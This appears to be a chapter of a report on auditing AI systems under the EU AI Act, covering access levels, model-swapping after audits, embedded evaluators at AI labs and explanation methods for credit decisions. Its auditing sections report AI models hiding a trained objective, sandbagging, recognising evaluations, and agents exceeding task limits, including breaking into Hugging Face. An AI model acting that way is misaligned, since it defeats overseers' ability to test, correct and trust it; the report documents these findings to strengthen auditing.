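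With black-box access, the auditor can submit inputs and see outputs but cannot see inside the system. The auditor could test the program with pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's first name and compare the rankings. Black-box access is also enough to measure the entrance camera's error rates. But black-box tests reveal only the faults that the auditor's inputs trigger.

Seeing the training data can help an auditor decide what to test. If the program learned from ten years of hiring decisions in which managers preferred men, the auditor knows to compare how it treats CVs from men and women. The auditor can also check whether the provider tested the program on applicants who were already in the training data, which would make it look more accurate than it is.

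White-box access also lets the auditor see the model's parameters (the numbers it learned in training) and its internal computations. The auditor can then calculate which small change to a CV would move that CV furthest down the list, while a black-box tester has to guess. An auditor with a copy of the model can also retrain it briefly to bring out behaviour that ordinary questions miss. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that a thorough audit needs both this access and information on how the developer built the system.

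The auditor may also be able to talk to staff and read internal records, such as incident logs and messages. If the provider ran six fairness tests and reported only the best one, the auditor is most likely to find out about the other five from these sources, because testing the model would not reveal them.

### A model that changes after the audit

In 2015, US authorities revealed that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars whose software recognised official emissions tests. The cars met the limit for nitrogen oxides in the laboratory but emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount on the road. The provider of an AI system could cheat with less engineering, by showing the auditor one model and using another afterwards.

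*Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) works out how much an auditor with black-box access can guarantee when a provider replaces its model after the audit. The paper assumes that the auditor can repeat its questions later, so the new model has to give the old answers to those questions but can answer all others differently.

Suppose 500 women and 500 men apply for jobs, and an auditor checks the program's decisions on 50 women and 50 men. The program selects 20 from each group, so the selection rates are equal. The provider then switches to a model that treats these 100 people as before but selects the other 450 men and rejects the other 450 women. The new model selects 470 of 500 men (94%) and 20 of 500 women (4%), but an auditor who rechecks only the same 100 applicants will see no change.

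The difference between the two selection rates has moved from zero to 90 percentage points in favour of men. The provider could equally have moved it 90 points in favour of women, so the total range is 1.8 on a scale where the maximum is 2. If *a* and *b* are the shares of the two groups that the auditor has checked, the range for a completely flexible model is

*D* = 2 − (*a* + *b*)

If the auditor checks 10% of each group, *D* = 2 − 0.2 = 1.8. To reduce *D* to 0.2, the auditor would have to check 90% of the applicants in each group.

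Godinot and colleagues prove that when a model is completely flexible, no strategy for choosing applicants gives the auditor a better guarantee than picking them at random. Such a model can give any combination of answers about different applicants, so the auditor can't infer one answer from another. The same is true if the auditor doesn't know what type of model the provider uses.

Simpler models leave less room for cheating. For example, a program might score applicants only by adding up points for experience, education and a test score. If the provider changes the points to disadvantage women in general, the results of some of the audited women will probably change too. An auditor who knows the program works this way can therefore infer a good deal about the unaudited applicants.

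Godinot and colleagues confirmed the pattern on three data sets, with 500 variants of four model types and audits covering 10% of the data. On income records for about 22,000 people, simple linear models left little room for manipulation, but the most flexible tree-based models left almost the full range of 2. On another data set, with only 395 students, even simple models could fit the audited answers and still change their answers on the rest of the data. The effect was weaker on COMPAS, a data set on reoffending. The experiments didn't include large neural networks, but the theory extends to any model that can memorise a moderate-sized sample and stay accurate on other data, which large networks can often do.

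These results describe the worst case for yes-or-no decisions about two groups. A real provider would have to cheat deliberately, keep its engineers quiet, and find a profitable model among those that match the audited answers. The theory also covers only one audit. An auditor who returned with 100 new applicants would measure the model the provider had switched to, and a provider would struggle to prepare for an auditor posing as an ordinary customer.

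Auditors with more access can more easily detect when software has been swapped. A digital fingerprint can reveal a swap in an entrance camera, but a hiring program usually runs on the provider's own servers, so the auditor would need a way to check what is running there. Godinot and colleagues hope their results will persuade regulators to ask for more than black-box access.

### Four teams and a planted objective

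Even an honest provider may not know what its model has learned. To test whether auditors could find such a problem, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a secret objective and asked four teams to find it (*Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, 2025).

The objective was to get high ratings from reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. The researchers wrote documents describing 52 invented biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, and trained the model on these documents. They then taught it to exploit 47 of the biases. It also exploited the other five without being taught to, which suggests it had learned the general objective. Further training taught it to hide the objective when asked about it.

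Four teams had three days to find a model's undisclosed objective. The three teams with access to the model's parameters and training data found it, but the fourth, which had only black-box access, did not.

This is good evidence that deeper access helps, but it comes from one model and one team without that access. The successful teams had both the parameters and the data, so the result doesn't show which mattered more. The data probably helped a great deal because they contained documents about the biases the model exploited. In an ordinary audit, the training data may not describe the model's flaws, and nobody knows in advance whether there is anything to find.

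Anthropic later gave a similar task to an AI agent, in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025). A single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts, and combining the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42%. Researchers have also rebuilt the model using Meta's openly available Llama, so outsiders can repeat the exercise.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a broader test, with 56 models that each have one of 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as secret loyalty to a country. An AI auditor did best with black-box tools that used other models to write many varied questions. Tools for looking inside the model sometimes helped, but less. Behaviour learned from documents was easier to find than behaviour learned from demonstrations, so the 2025 experiment may have been relatively easy.

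An auditor who can retrain a model has a better chance of detecting that it is underperforming on purpose. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), researchers at the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tried to tell such models from honest ones. Black-box tests failed because the models imitated weaker ones convincingly. Training on a single correct solution restored the hidden ability, but it sometimes improved honest models too, which could lead to false accusations.

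White-box access does not guarantee that an auditor will find a hidden fault, and a good set of questions put to the system can reveal more than a poor inspection of its internals. But an auditor with full access has more options than one with only black-box access, because they can use black-box methods as well as inspect the internals.

### What European law lets assessors see

Under Annex VII of the AI Act, a notified body gets full access to the provider's training, validation and testing data where relevant, limited to what its task requires. It can ask for the model and its parameters only if it has exhausted all other reasonable ways of checking conformity and these have proved insufficient. It must also give reasons for the request, and EU law on trade secrets still applies.

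For the entrance camera, this order usually makes sense, because testing it on volunteers reveals more about its error rates than inspecting millions of parameters. It makes less sense for faults that tests are bad at finding. The notified body must first show that its other methods are insufficient, which is difficult if they have found nothing suspicious. A body that wants to keep the provider as a customer also has a commercial reason not to ask for access.

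Market surveillance authorities have similar rights after a system is sold. Article 74, as published by Mishcon de Reya, gives them full access to the documentation and data sets they need for their tasks, remotely if necessary. They can see source code only if they need it to assess conformity and if tests based on the provider's data and documentation have been exhausted or proved insufficient.

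Source code can be of limited use to an authority investigating a neural network. It contains instructions for training and running the network, but what the network learned is in the parameters, which this rule doesn't mention. To get them, the authority would probably have to rely on the EU's general market surveillance regulation of 2019. That regulation lets authorities demand technical data and access to embedded software, inspect premises without warning, buy products under a cover identity and reverse-engineer them. According to the summary on the European Commission's *Article 74* page, authorities can also exercise some of their powers remotely.

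The European Commission's AI Office has broader powers over general-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks and include those behind chatbots. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the Office can evaluate such a model to judge compliance when the information it has requested is not enough, or to investigate systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks from the most capable models. It can appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including source code. Providers that refuse face fines, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

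Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the European Commission can ask for access to a model's parameters and the computers that run it, and for the ability to inspect and change the model's state during a conversation. It can demand every level of access that the provider's own employees have. It can also make the provider switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do, so that the provider can't learn the test questions.

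As a result, the EU can examine a chatbot's model more deeply than a national authority can easily examine a program that rejects job applicants. The difference is partly justified because a general-purpose model has many more possible uses and faults, although applicants rejected by a biased program may not find that reason convincing.

The Commission may have few suitable experts to choose from. When it judges their independence, it has to consider any contracts they had with AI providers in at least the previous 12 months. The organisations with the most experience of testing unreleased models usually gained it under agreements with those providers. Such contracts don't automatically exclude an expert, but providers can object to one.

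External evaluation before release mostly depends on the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025, which providers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories of its safety chapter promise to have independent evaluators test their most capable models, in addition to their own tests. They can skip the independent tests if the new model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they looked early for qualified evaluators and found none. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused. Providers send available reports from outside evaluators to the AI Office, but the code gives evaluators no general right to publish everything they find.

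### Evaluators inside the laboratories

AI companies used to invite outsiders mainly to test a model shortly before release. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* dates the company's support for independent tests of early model versions to GPT-4. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI went further and gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chain of thought, the text a model writes while it works out an answer.

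Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why tests of the finished model are not enough. Apollo, which tests AI models for deception, points out that a company may use a model internally long before selling it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and according to Apollo the problem arose much earlier in development than outsiders usually test. The risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place it uses the model, and an evaluator can't learn about these procedures by questioning the model.

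Anthropic has gone furthest in opening its offices to evaluators. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR staff would receive employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees also have company equipment and a workspace. Anthropic can't veto their reports (see also Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and weaker rights to publish.

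The first results show that such access can reveal how close a case is when the public report does not. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research considerably, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version of the same report, Anthropic was less certain and considered it plausible that the factor exceeded two, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from the models in use in July was low, but thought they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

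The arrangement also has limits, since a redaction can be "narrow" in its purpose and still cover most of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to say that this evidence had been redacted, and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

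In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access. The pilot programme that followed in November appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors. They can publish their findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

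The terms differ between the four. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI looking for attempts by models to undermine the controls on them. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms, under which OpenAI may not ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. But if an engineer tells Apollo, for example, that somebody switched off a monitor, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can prove it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm such a statement, Apollo may report the refusal.

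Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually open about the pilot's restrictions. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, has six weeks with a handful of models, and OpenAI approves the staff and decides on any request for more access. Transluce takes no payment and will publish which requests OpenAI refused. It will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but is not allowed to publish anything about it. The complete report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Reporting to the committee is better than reporting to no one, but outsiders have no other way to examine internal models.

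METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and it is closer to an internal audit than a third-party one.

Outside audits are also becoming part of American policy. Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits, which large developers of the most capable models will need every year from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

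| Arrangement | What the evaluators can see | Who can redact, delay or block publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Much of what employees see | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but has no veto |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Agreed models, training records and staff | OpenAI can ask for redactions and delays, and must confirm staff statements that Apollo can't prove |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models and selected tests | OpenAI can ask for redactions and delays, and results on internal-only models stay private |
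| White House commitments | Depends on the auditor's contract | No common rules are readily available |
| Illinois audits | Annual audits from 2028 | The first audits will show how much developers can withhold |
| EU AI Office | Up to everything employees see | The provider has no veto, but the Commission must protect business secrets |

Only the AI Office can fine developers that sell in the EU, wherever they are based, for refusing access to their models. An invited evaluator can complain and publish the refusal, which may embarrass the company, but then has to work with whatever access the company allows. Evaluators also need skill. Their expertise and repeatable tests matter too, according to Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, cited by EconoTimes.

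### Trade secrets and security

Companies have good reasons to worry about trade secrets. A notified body may assess two competing cameras in the same year, and an assessor who has seen how one provider trains its software can't forget it. For a small company, the training method may be its only valuable asset. Anthropic also argues that some information about its models could help malicious actors.

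These are strong arguments for limiting what an auditor publishes or takes away, but much weaker ones for limiting what the auditor sees. The camera's provider could let the assessor examine the parameters on a computer in the provider's office, without handing over a copy. Notified bodies and authorities also have a legal duty of confidentiality. Readers would still have to trust conclusions whose evidence they can't check, but a second auditor with the same access could check it for them without the company having to publish any of it.

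Security is a harder problem, because a thief who steals a powerful model's parameters can use it without the company's safeguards, and every additional copy or account is another target. Evaluations themselves can also cause harm. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes one of the institute's cybersecurity tests, in which AI agents went beyond the limits of their task and took sustained action against real people. The institute paused its riskiest tests, restricted the agents' internet access, introduced live monitoring and redesigned the evaluations before resuming most of its work.

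Having evaluators work in the company's offices reduces the number of copies, but it also lets the company watch them work and learn the test questions. The Commission can address this by having logging switched off, but that removes records that would help trace a leak. Having someone other than the company keep the logs might be a sensible compromise.

Evaluators who spend months among a company's staff may also start to see things as the staff do. Anthropic compares METR's team to examiners who work inside a bank, and bank supervisors rotate such examiners partly for this reason. AI evaluators could rotate too, although few people are qualified to replace them.

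### When the model recognises the test

Volkswagen's engineers programmed their cars to recognise a test, but language models can learn to do this without anyone intending it. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AISI, 2026) reports that in 96% of cases in the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an evaluation of its behaviour.

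A good result can be much weaker evidence if the model suspected it was being tested. Suppose an evaluator runs 1,000 scenarios in which a model could deceive its user, and it never does. By the formula used for the entrance camera, the rate of deception is probably below 3/1,000, or 0.3%. But if the model suspected a test in 960 of the scenarios, only 40 show how it behaves when it doesn't suspect one. The bound for those situations is 3/40, or 7.5%.

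The true loss may be smaller, because suspecting a test doesn't necessarily make a model behave better. If suspicion makes no difference, all 1,000 scenarios count. The loss may also be larger, because the model could recognise a test without writing this down. The evaluator can't tell how large the loss is from the answers alone.

A failed test remains informative even if the model suspected it was being tested. If the model deceives its user despite that suspicion, the evaluator has found a real problem, although it may occur only in tests. A passed test may not be informative in that situation, which is awkward for certificates because they depend on passed tests.

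Deeper access helps to some extent. An evaluator who can read the chain of thought can at least count how often the model mentions that it might be being tested. With white-box access, researchers can also try to suppress the internal signals associated with that suspicion and see whether the behaviour changes. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model misbehaved more often in some tests when the company did this in 2025, an effect that a black-box auditor would have missed.

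But these methods may become less reliable. For *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts and concluded that the foundations of current auditing would probably erode unless developers act to preserve them. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) later reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make AI agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they expected. A chain of thought, for example, helps an auditor only if it is readable and reflects what the model is doing.

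The entrance camera's software only compares faces, so it could not detect a test unless its provider deliberately built in that ability. A hiring program based on a large language model, however, might detect that a batch of CVs looks artificial, for instance because 50 pairs differ only in the first name, and treat those CVs more evenly than real ones. Its auditor should therefore also examine the program's decisions on real applicants, which requires access to the employer's records.

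## What must be explained under European law, and how is that tested?

The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to help deployers interpret the outputs, and requires deployers to explain certain decisions to the people they affect. It doesn't prescribe an explanation technique, demand a model that people can fully understand, or set a test for the quality of explanations. Testers can measure several properties of an explanation, such as whether it stays the same when the input barely changes. But the European standard that could specify what to measure is still a draft.

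### Who has to explain what to whom

Suppose a software company provides a bank with a program that scores loan applicants. A loan officer reads the scores, and the bank sends applicants its decision. Credit scoring is a high-risk use under Annex III, so three articles of the Act are relevant.

The text on the European Commission's *Article 13* page requires the software company to design its program to be transparent enough for the bank to interpret the scores and use them appropriately. The company must also provide instructions for use that cover the program's purpose, accuracy and limitations. "Where applicable", the instructions must describe any technical ability the program has to provide information that helps explain an output. A company whose program has no such ability could argue that it has nothing to describe, but it would still have to make the scores interpretable in some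 other way.

Article 14 concerns the people who oversee the system, in this case the loan officer. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the officer must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of the temptation to over-rely on it, and override it. The article mentions interpretation tools only as an example of what to take into account.

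Article 14 also bars the deployer of a remote biometric identification system, such as the entrance camera, from acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with possible exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. Read literally, the rule would require two people to confirm each employee's match before the door opens, which would leave little reason to use the camera. This is another reason for the camera's provider to switch to badges and one-to-one comparison.

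Article 86 gives the rejected applicant a right to an explanation from the bank, not the software company. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, the bank must clearly and meaningfully explain the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the applicant considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It covers all Annex III uses except critical infrastructure. If the loan officer rejected the applicant because of a low score and an inconsistent payslip, the bank must mention both.

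Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation only where other EU law does not already provide one. EU data protection law already lets people ask for meaningful information about the logic of fully automated decisions, so Article 86 matters most when a person makes the decision with a program's help. In February 2025, in a case about a credit check by Dun & Bradstreet, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that sending the person a complex formula does not satisfy the data protection duty, but that explaining how different personal data would have changed the result might.

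*Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, calls for explanations under Article 86 that enable people to challenge decisions effectively. That is a sensible standard, because a loan applicant who learns only that "several financial factors" led to a rejection can't tell whether the bank used a wrong figure. However, Commission slides in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025) explain that Article 86 has no practical effect until the rules that classify systems as high-risk apply, which for credit scoring is now December 2027.

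The three articles do not prescribe a technique. The software company could use a complex neural network and add a tool that explains its outputs, or it could use a short table of points that the loan officer can read directly. In *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation*, Hummel, Stenberg and colleagues (2026) analysed a program that helps hospitals decide which patients can leave intensive care. They found that the Act imposes duties without concrete technical requirements, and chose their explanation method based mainly on what the clinicians needed.

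### One rejected loan, several reasons

An invented loan-scoring program, simple enough to check by hand, shows how the main explanation methods work. The program gives one point for every €100 of monthly income. It adds 20 points for savings of at least €5,000, or 30 points if the applicant also earns at least €2,500 a month. The bank approves applicants who score at least 40 points.

An applicant who earns €2,000 a month and has €1,000 in savings gets 20 points, so the bank rejects her. A typical applicant at this bank earns €3,000, has €10,000 in savings and gets 60 points.

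SHAP is a feature attribution method, which means that it divides a score among the pieces of information, or features, that went into it. It starts from an average score, for which the typical applicant's 60 points can stand in here, and replaces the typical values with the rejected applicant's values one at a time. If it replaces income first, the score falls from 60 to 40, and replacing savings then takes it to 20. If it replaces savings first, the score falls from 60 to 30, and income takes it to 20. SHAP averages the two orders:

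Income: (−20 − 10)/2 = −15

Savings: (−20 − 30)/2 = −25

The two contributions add up to −40, the difference between 60 and 20. According to SHAP, savings are the main reason for the rejection. With 20 features, an exact calculation would consider more than a million combinations, so tools often use approximations.

LIME, another attribution method, tries random variations of the applicant's data and fits a simple formula to the results. Suppose it varies her income between €1,800 and €2,200 and her savings between €500 and €1,500. The score changes by one point for every €100 of income and doesn't react to savings at all, because none of the variations reaches €5,000. LIME therefore attributes the score to income alone. With a wider range of savings, it would give savings some weight too.

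A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different decision. With €5,000 in savings, the applicant would have had 40 points and received the loan. An income of €4,000 would also have been enough, so even one method can produce two different reasons for the same decision.

Some rule-based methods look for a short condition that accounts for the output. One of them, Anchors, might find that the program rejects everyone who earns less than €4,000 and has less than €5,000 in savings. Others build a small decision tree that imitates the program.

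Saliency maps are mainly for images. They colour the parts of a picture that most affected the output, often by calculating how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. They would be useless for the loan but could show which parts of a face most affected the output of the entrance camera's software.

| Method | Reason for the same rejection |
|---|---|
| SHAP | Mostly savings (−25 points), partly income (−15) |
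| LIME, with small variations | Only income |
| Counterfactual | Savings below €5,000, or income below €4,000 |
| Rule | Income below €4,000 and savings below €5,000 |

All of these explanations describe the program correctly, but they differ because SHAP compares the applicant with a typical one, LIME with people almost exactly like her, and a counterfactual with somebody who got the loan. The choice of method matters to applicants. If young applicants rarely have €5,000 in savings, the savings rule may disadvantage them, and a letter based on this LIME result would leave that rule out. The provider does its own assessment of the program, so no outsider has to approve the choice of method before sale.

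### What a tester can measure

A tester can at least check whether an explanation has the properties that its users would expect.

A faithful explanation matches what produced the output, so if a model is biased, the explanation has to show the bias (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026, *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*). A tester can check faithfulness by replacing the explanation's highest-ranked feature with its typical value, then doing the same for a low-ranked feature. The first replacement should change the score more. For the rejected applicant, typical savings raise the score from 20 to 40, while a typical income raises it only to 30. SHAP's ranking passes this test, but LIME's fails. LIME would pass if the tester changed each feature only slightly, so the tester has to fix the size of the changes in advance and justify it.

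Stability means that small, unimportant changes in the input lead to small changes in the explanation. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, give a definition for SHAP that a tester can use. If Φⱼ(*x*₀) is the contribution of feature *j* for one applicant, then for every similar applicant *x* in a chosen region

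|Φⱼ(*x*) − Φⱼ(*x*₀)| ≤ εⱼ

where εⱼ is the largest difference the tester will tolerate. Suppose the limit is two points, and two applicants with €1,000 in savings earn €2,400 and €2,500. Their scores are almost the same, at 24 and 25. But income's contribution is −11 for one and −5 for the other, and the contribution of savings is −25 for one and −30 for the other, so SHAP fails. The fault lies in the program, which gives a larger savings bonus from €2,500, and the explanation reflects this faithfully. With LIME, a tester should also repeat the explanation for the same applicant, because its random variations can produce a different result each time.

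Completeness is the degree to which an explanation covers everything that affected the output. A tester can add up the contributions that the user sees and compare them with the total. If the bank's letter mentions only savings, it covers 25 of the 40 points, or 62.5%. If some contributions were positive and others negative, the tester would have to ignore the signs so that they don't cancel out. The intensive care program shows clinicians the five most important features behind its prediction of how long a patient will stay, and the same test would tell them whether those five account for most of the prediction or only half of it. A full list of SHAP values always passes because the values add up by design, but it doesn't reveal that the savings bonus depends on income.

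Testers have to try explanations on people to find out whether they are understandable. A tester could ask 40 loan officers to predict the program's decisions on ten new applicants, and give only half the officers explanations of earlier decisions. If the officers with explanations predict 85% of the decisions correctly and the others 60%, the explanations help. Some of the cases should contain a wrong score, because an explanation that makes a wrong score look convincing would defeat the purpose of human oversight. Explanations for applicants need a separate test with people who don't work in a bank.

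A provider can't easily get top results on all four properties. For example, a letter that mentions every feature may be complete but too long for most applicants to understand, while one that gives a single clear reason leaves things out.

### A ranking of explanation methods

Sovrano and colleagues scored ten widely used methods against the Act in April 2026. They started from 30 surveys covering over 100 methods and kept the methods that appeared in at least ten surveys.

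The researchers rated each method from 1 to 5 on seven properties, including stability, completeness and brevity. ChatGPT produced the first ratings, and the researchers checked them against the literature and changed all of them. A legal expert on the team worked out which properties each article requires. A mandatory property has a weight of 1, a preferable one 0.75 and a partly required one 0.5. The researchers rescaled the ratings to a maximum of 1, took a weighted average within each of three groups (faithfulness, robustness and complexity), and averaged the groups. They also excluded methods that don't fit the article's purpose. For example, a method that shows only average effects across all applicants can't explain one person's rejection under Article 86.

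For Article 86, for example, SHAP got 5 out of 5 on both faithfulness properties that the researchers consider mandatory, which gives 1.0. For robustness, it got 4 for stability (weight 1) and 4 for resistance to manipulation (weight 0.5), which gives (0.8 + 0.5 × 0.8)/1.5 = 0.8. It got 3 for brevity, which gives 0.6. Its overall score is (1.0 + 0.8 + 0.6)/3 = 0.8.

| Provision | Highest scores |
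|---|---|
| Article 86, explanation for the affected person | SHAP 0.80, Anchors 0.68, RuleSHAP 0.67 |
| Articles 13 and 14, information and oversight | SHAP 0.84, RuleSHAP 0.70, PDP 0.65 |
| Article 11 and Annex IV, technical documentation | SHAP 0.76, RuleSHAP 0.73, PDP 0.70 |

RuleSHAP uses SHAP values to find rules, and PDP draws curves that show a feature's average effect.

The averages can hide serious weaknesses. Anchors ranked second for Article 86 despite getting the lowest possible rating for stability, which the researchers consider mandatory under that article. Its short rules got the top score for brevity, which made up for the low stability rating in the average. An unstable method could give a rejected applicant different reasons for the same decision on different days.

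The ratings are also open to dispute. Sovrano and colleagues gave SHAP a 4 for stability because its values usually stay the same for a fixed model and input. But Günther and colleagues show a heart disease model in which patients of almost the same age get SHAP values for age with opposite signs. If SHAP had received a 1 for stability, as LIME did, its score for Article 86 would drop to 0.67, slightly below that of Anchors. Sovrano and colleagues found that varying the legal weights by up to 0.2 did not change the ranking, but they did not vary the ratings in the same way.

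Sovrano and colleagues warn that the scores don't prove compliance. A score describes a method in general, while the Act applies to a particular system and, under Article 86, to a particular decision. The bank could use SHAP with a poor approximation, run it on an old version of the program, or send the applicant a bar chart without explanation. None of this would lower SHAP's score. The study is more useful to a provider choosing a method than to an assessor judging how the provider used it.

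### Checking that an explanation exists

The checklist by Buscemi and colleagues includes two explainability tests. In the first, an assessor verifies that the system uses a recognised local technique, such as feature attribution, to provide explanations that people can understand. In the second, the assessor checks whether visualisation tools highlight relevant parts of the input.

Both checks mainly establish that an explanation tool is present. The loan program would probably pass the first with either SHAP or LIME, even though they give the applicant different reasons. A strict assessor could take "human-understandable" as a reason to test the explanations on loan officers, or "relevant" as a reason to change the highlighted parts and see whether the output changes. But the checklist specifies neither a test nor a minimum result, so a hurried assessor could accept a few plausible charts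 without testing them.

These checks leave all four measurable properties largely unexamined. The assessor wouldn't learn whether the features named in an explanation affected the score, whether similar applicants get similar explanations, how much the explanation omits, or whether its users understand it. The checks also don't require the assessor to repeat anything after an update, although a new version of the program may base the same decision on different factors.

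In the trial with Scania's attack detector, the explainability entry records that engineers use SHAP to validate which features contributed to an alarm, and that logical rules provide additional reasoning. Using two methods is better because engineers could investigate any disagreement between them, but the entry doesn't include how often they agreed. Using SHAP to validate the model's reasoning also assumes that the SHAP values are faithful to that reasoning, which an assessor would want to test.

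Another entry, on record-keeping, is more promising. It calls for engineers to log the alarms and the SHAP explanations that reviewers saw. With these logs and the right version of the model, an assessor could recalculate a sample of old explanations and test them for faithfulness and stability.

### Explanation cards

Günther and colleagues want providers to attach an explanation card to each explanation. The card states how far the explanation holds and what the reader can and cannot conclude from it. This makes the provider responsible for preventing misunderstandings, so a loan applicant, for example, does not have to know the weaknesses of counterfactual explanations.

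The example uses an old German data set with amounts in Deutschmarks. A program rejects an applicant who has no savings, and the explanation advises saving 100 marks. The card adds that this advice holds only as long as the applicant doesn't open a checking account, a condition few people would guess. It also states that housing and other loans make no difference, that a new job or another dependant might change the result, and that similar applicants under 26.5 get the same advice.

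The card addresses three assumptions that applicants naturally make: that saving more than the required amount will also work, that the advice will still hold if other things change slightly while they save, and that people like them get similar advice. None of these has to be true for a complex model. Günther and colleagues prove that a counterfactual provides no reliable information about how the model behaves if it has no region of stability, either around the recommended change or around the applicant's present situation.

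A card for the woman with €1,000 in savings could state that €5,000 or more will be enough as long as her income doesn't fall below €2,000. That condition matters because €5,000 would give her exactly 40 points. If she needs two years to save the money and takes a pay cut of €100 a month in the meantime, the bank will reject her again. Without the card, she wouldn't know why following the bank's advice had failed.

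Cards for SHAP are more technical. One example is for a doctor who wants to understand a heart disease prediction for a 43-year-old. It plots the 50 most similar patients' SHAP values for age, with two lines showing how much the prediction can rise or fall when only age changes. If the lines are far apart, the doctor can't use the SHAP values to judge how age affects the prediction. In one of the examples, the plotted values suggested that the predicted risk would rise with the patient's age, but it fell.

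An auditor can use a card as evidence because it makes claims that a test could refute. In the loan example, the auditor could randomly generate 300 fictitious applicants who earn at least €2,000 and have at least €5,000 in savings, and run them through the program. A single rejection would show that the card is wrong. If the program approves all 300, the result supports the claim, using the same formula as for the entrance camera, that the card is wrong for fewer than 1% of applicants generated in this way. The auditor needs only black-box access and a record of which version of the program produced the card. The bank could keep each card with its decision so that an authority can check it later if it receives a complaint.

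The proposal is still at an early stage. The cards are designed for tables of data, so they wouldn't suit the entrance camera's images. The loan example uses a decision tree, where the limits are easy to read off, but a provider with a large neural network would have to search for them. Günther and colleagues leave it to future studies to test whether cards reduce misunderstandings. They also caution that a card can't make every explanation useful, and may show only that the region of stability is too small, which would be valuable for an auditor to know even if it disappointed the applicant.

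Günther and colleagues suggest that providers could use cards to meet some of their duties under Article 13, and that deployers could base their Article 86 explanations on them. No law or harmonised standard requires cards or gives them any special status.

### The transparency standard

A harmonised standard could settle which properties a provider has to test. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists a draft standard on transparency, prEN 18229-2, which covers terminology, requirements and guidance for any sector. The Official Journal does not list the draft yet.

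The committee has changed its plans for this standard more than once. It originally planned to cover logging, transparency and human oversight together in Part 1. By March 2026, it planned a separate part for transparency and human oversight, according to *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) from ISS, the Serbian standards institute. It has since split these into two parts. The draft of Part 1, now only on logging, went out for comment in May, according to the cover of CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). The comment period for Part 3, on human oversight, ended in Germany on 7 October, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). No date for the transparency draft is readily available.

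The split makes some sense, since a bank's instructions for use are different from a loan officer's power to override a score. But an explanation of a score serves both, so the two parts will have to fit together. Like the accuracy standard, the transparency standard will probably let providers set their own limits. It could still require them to choose a test for each property, set the limit in advance and report the result.

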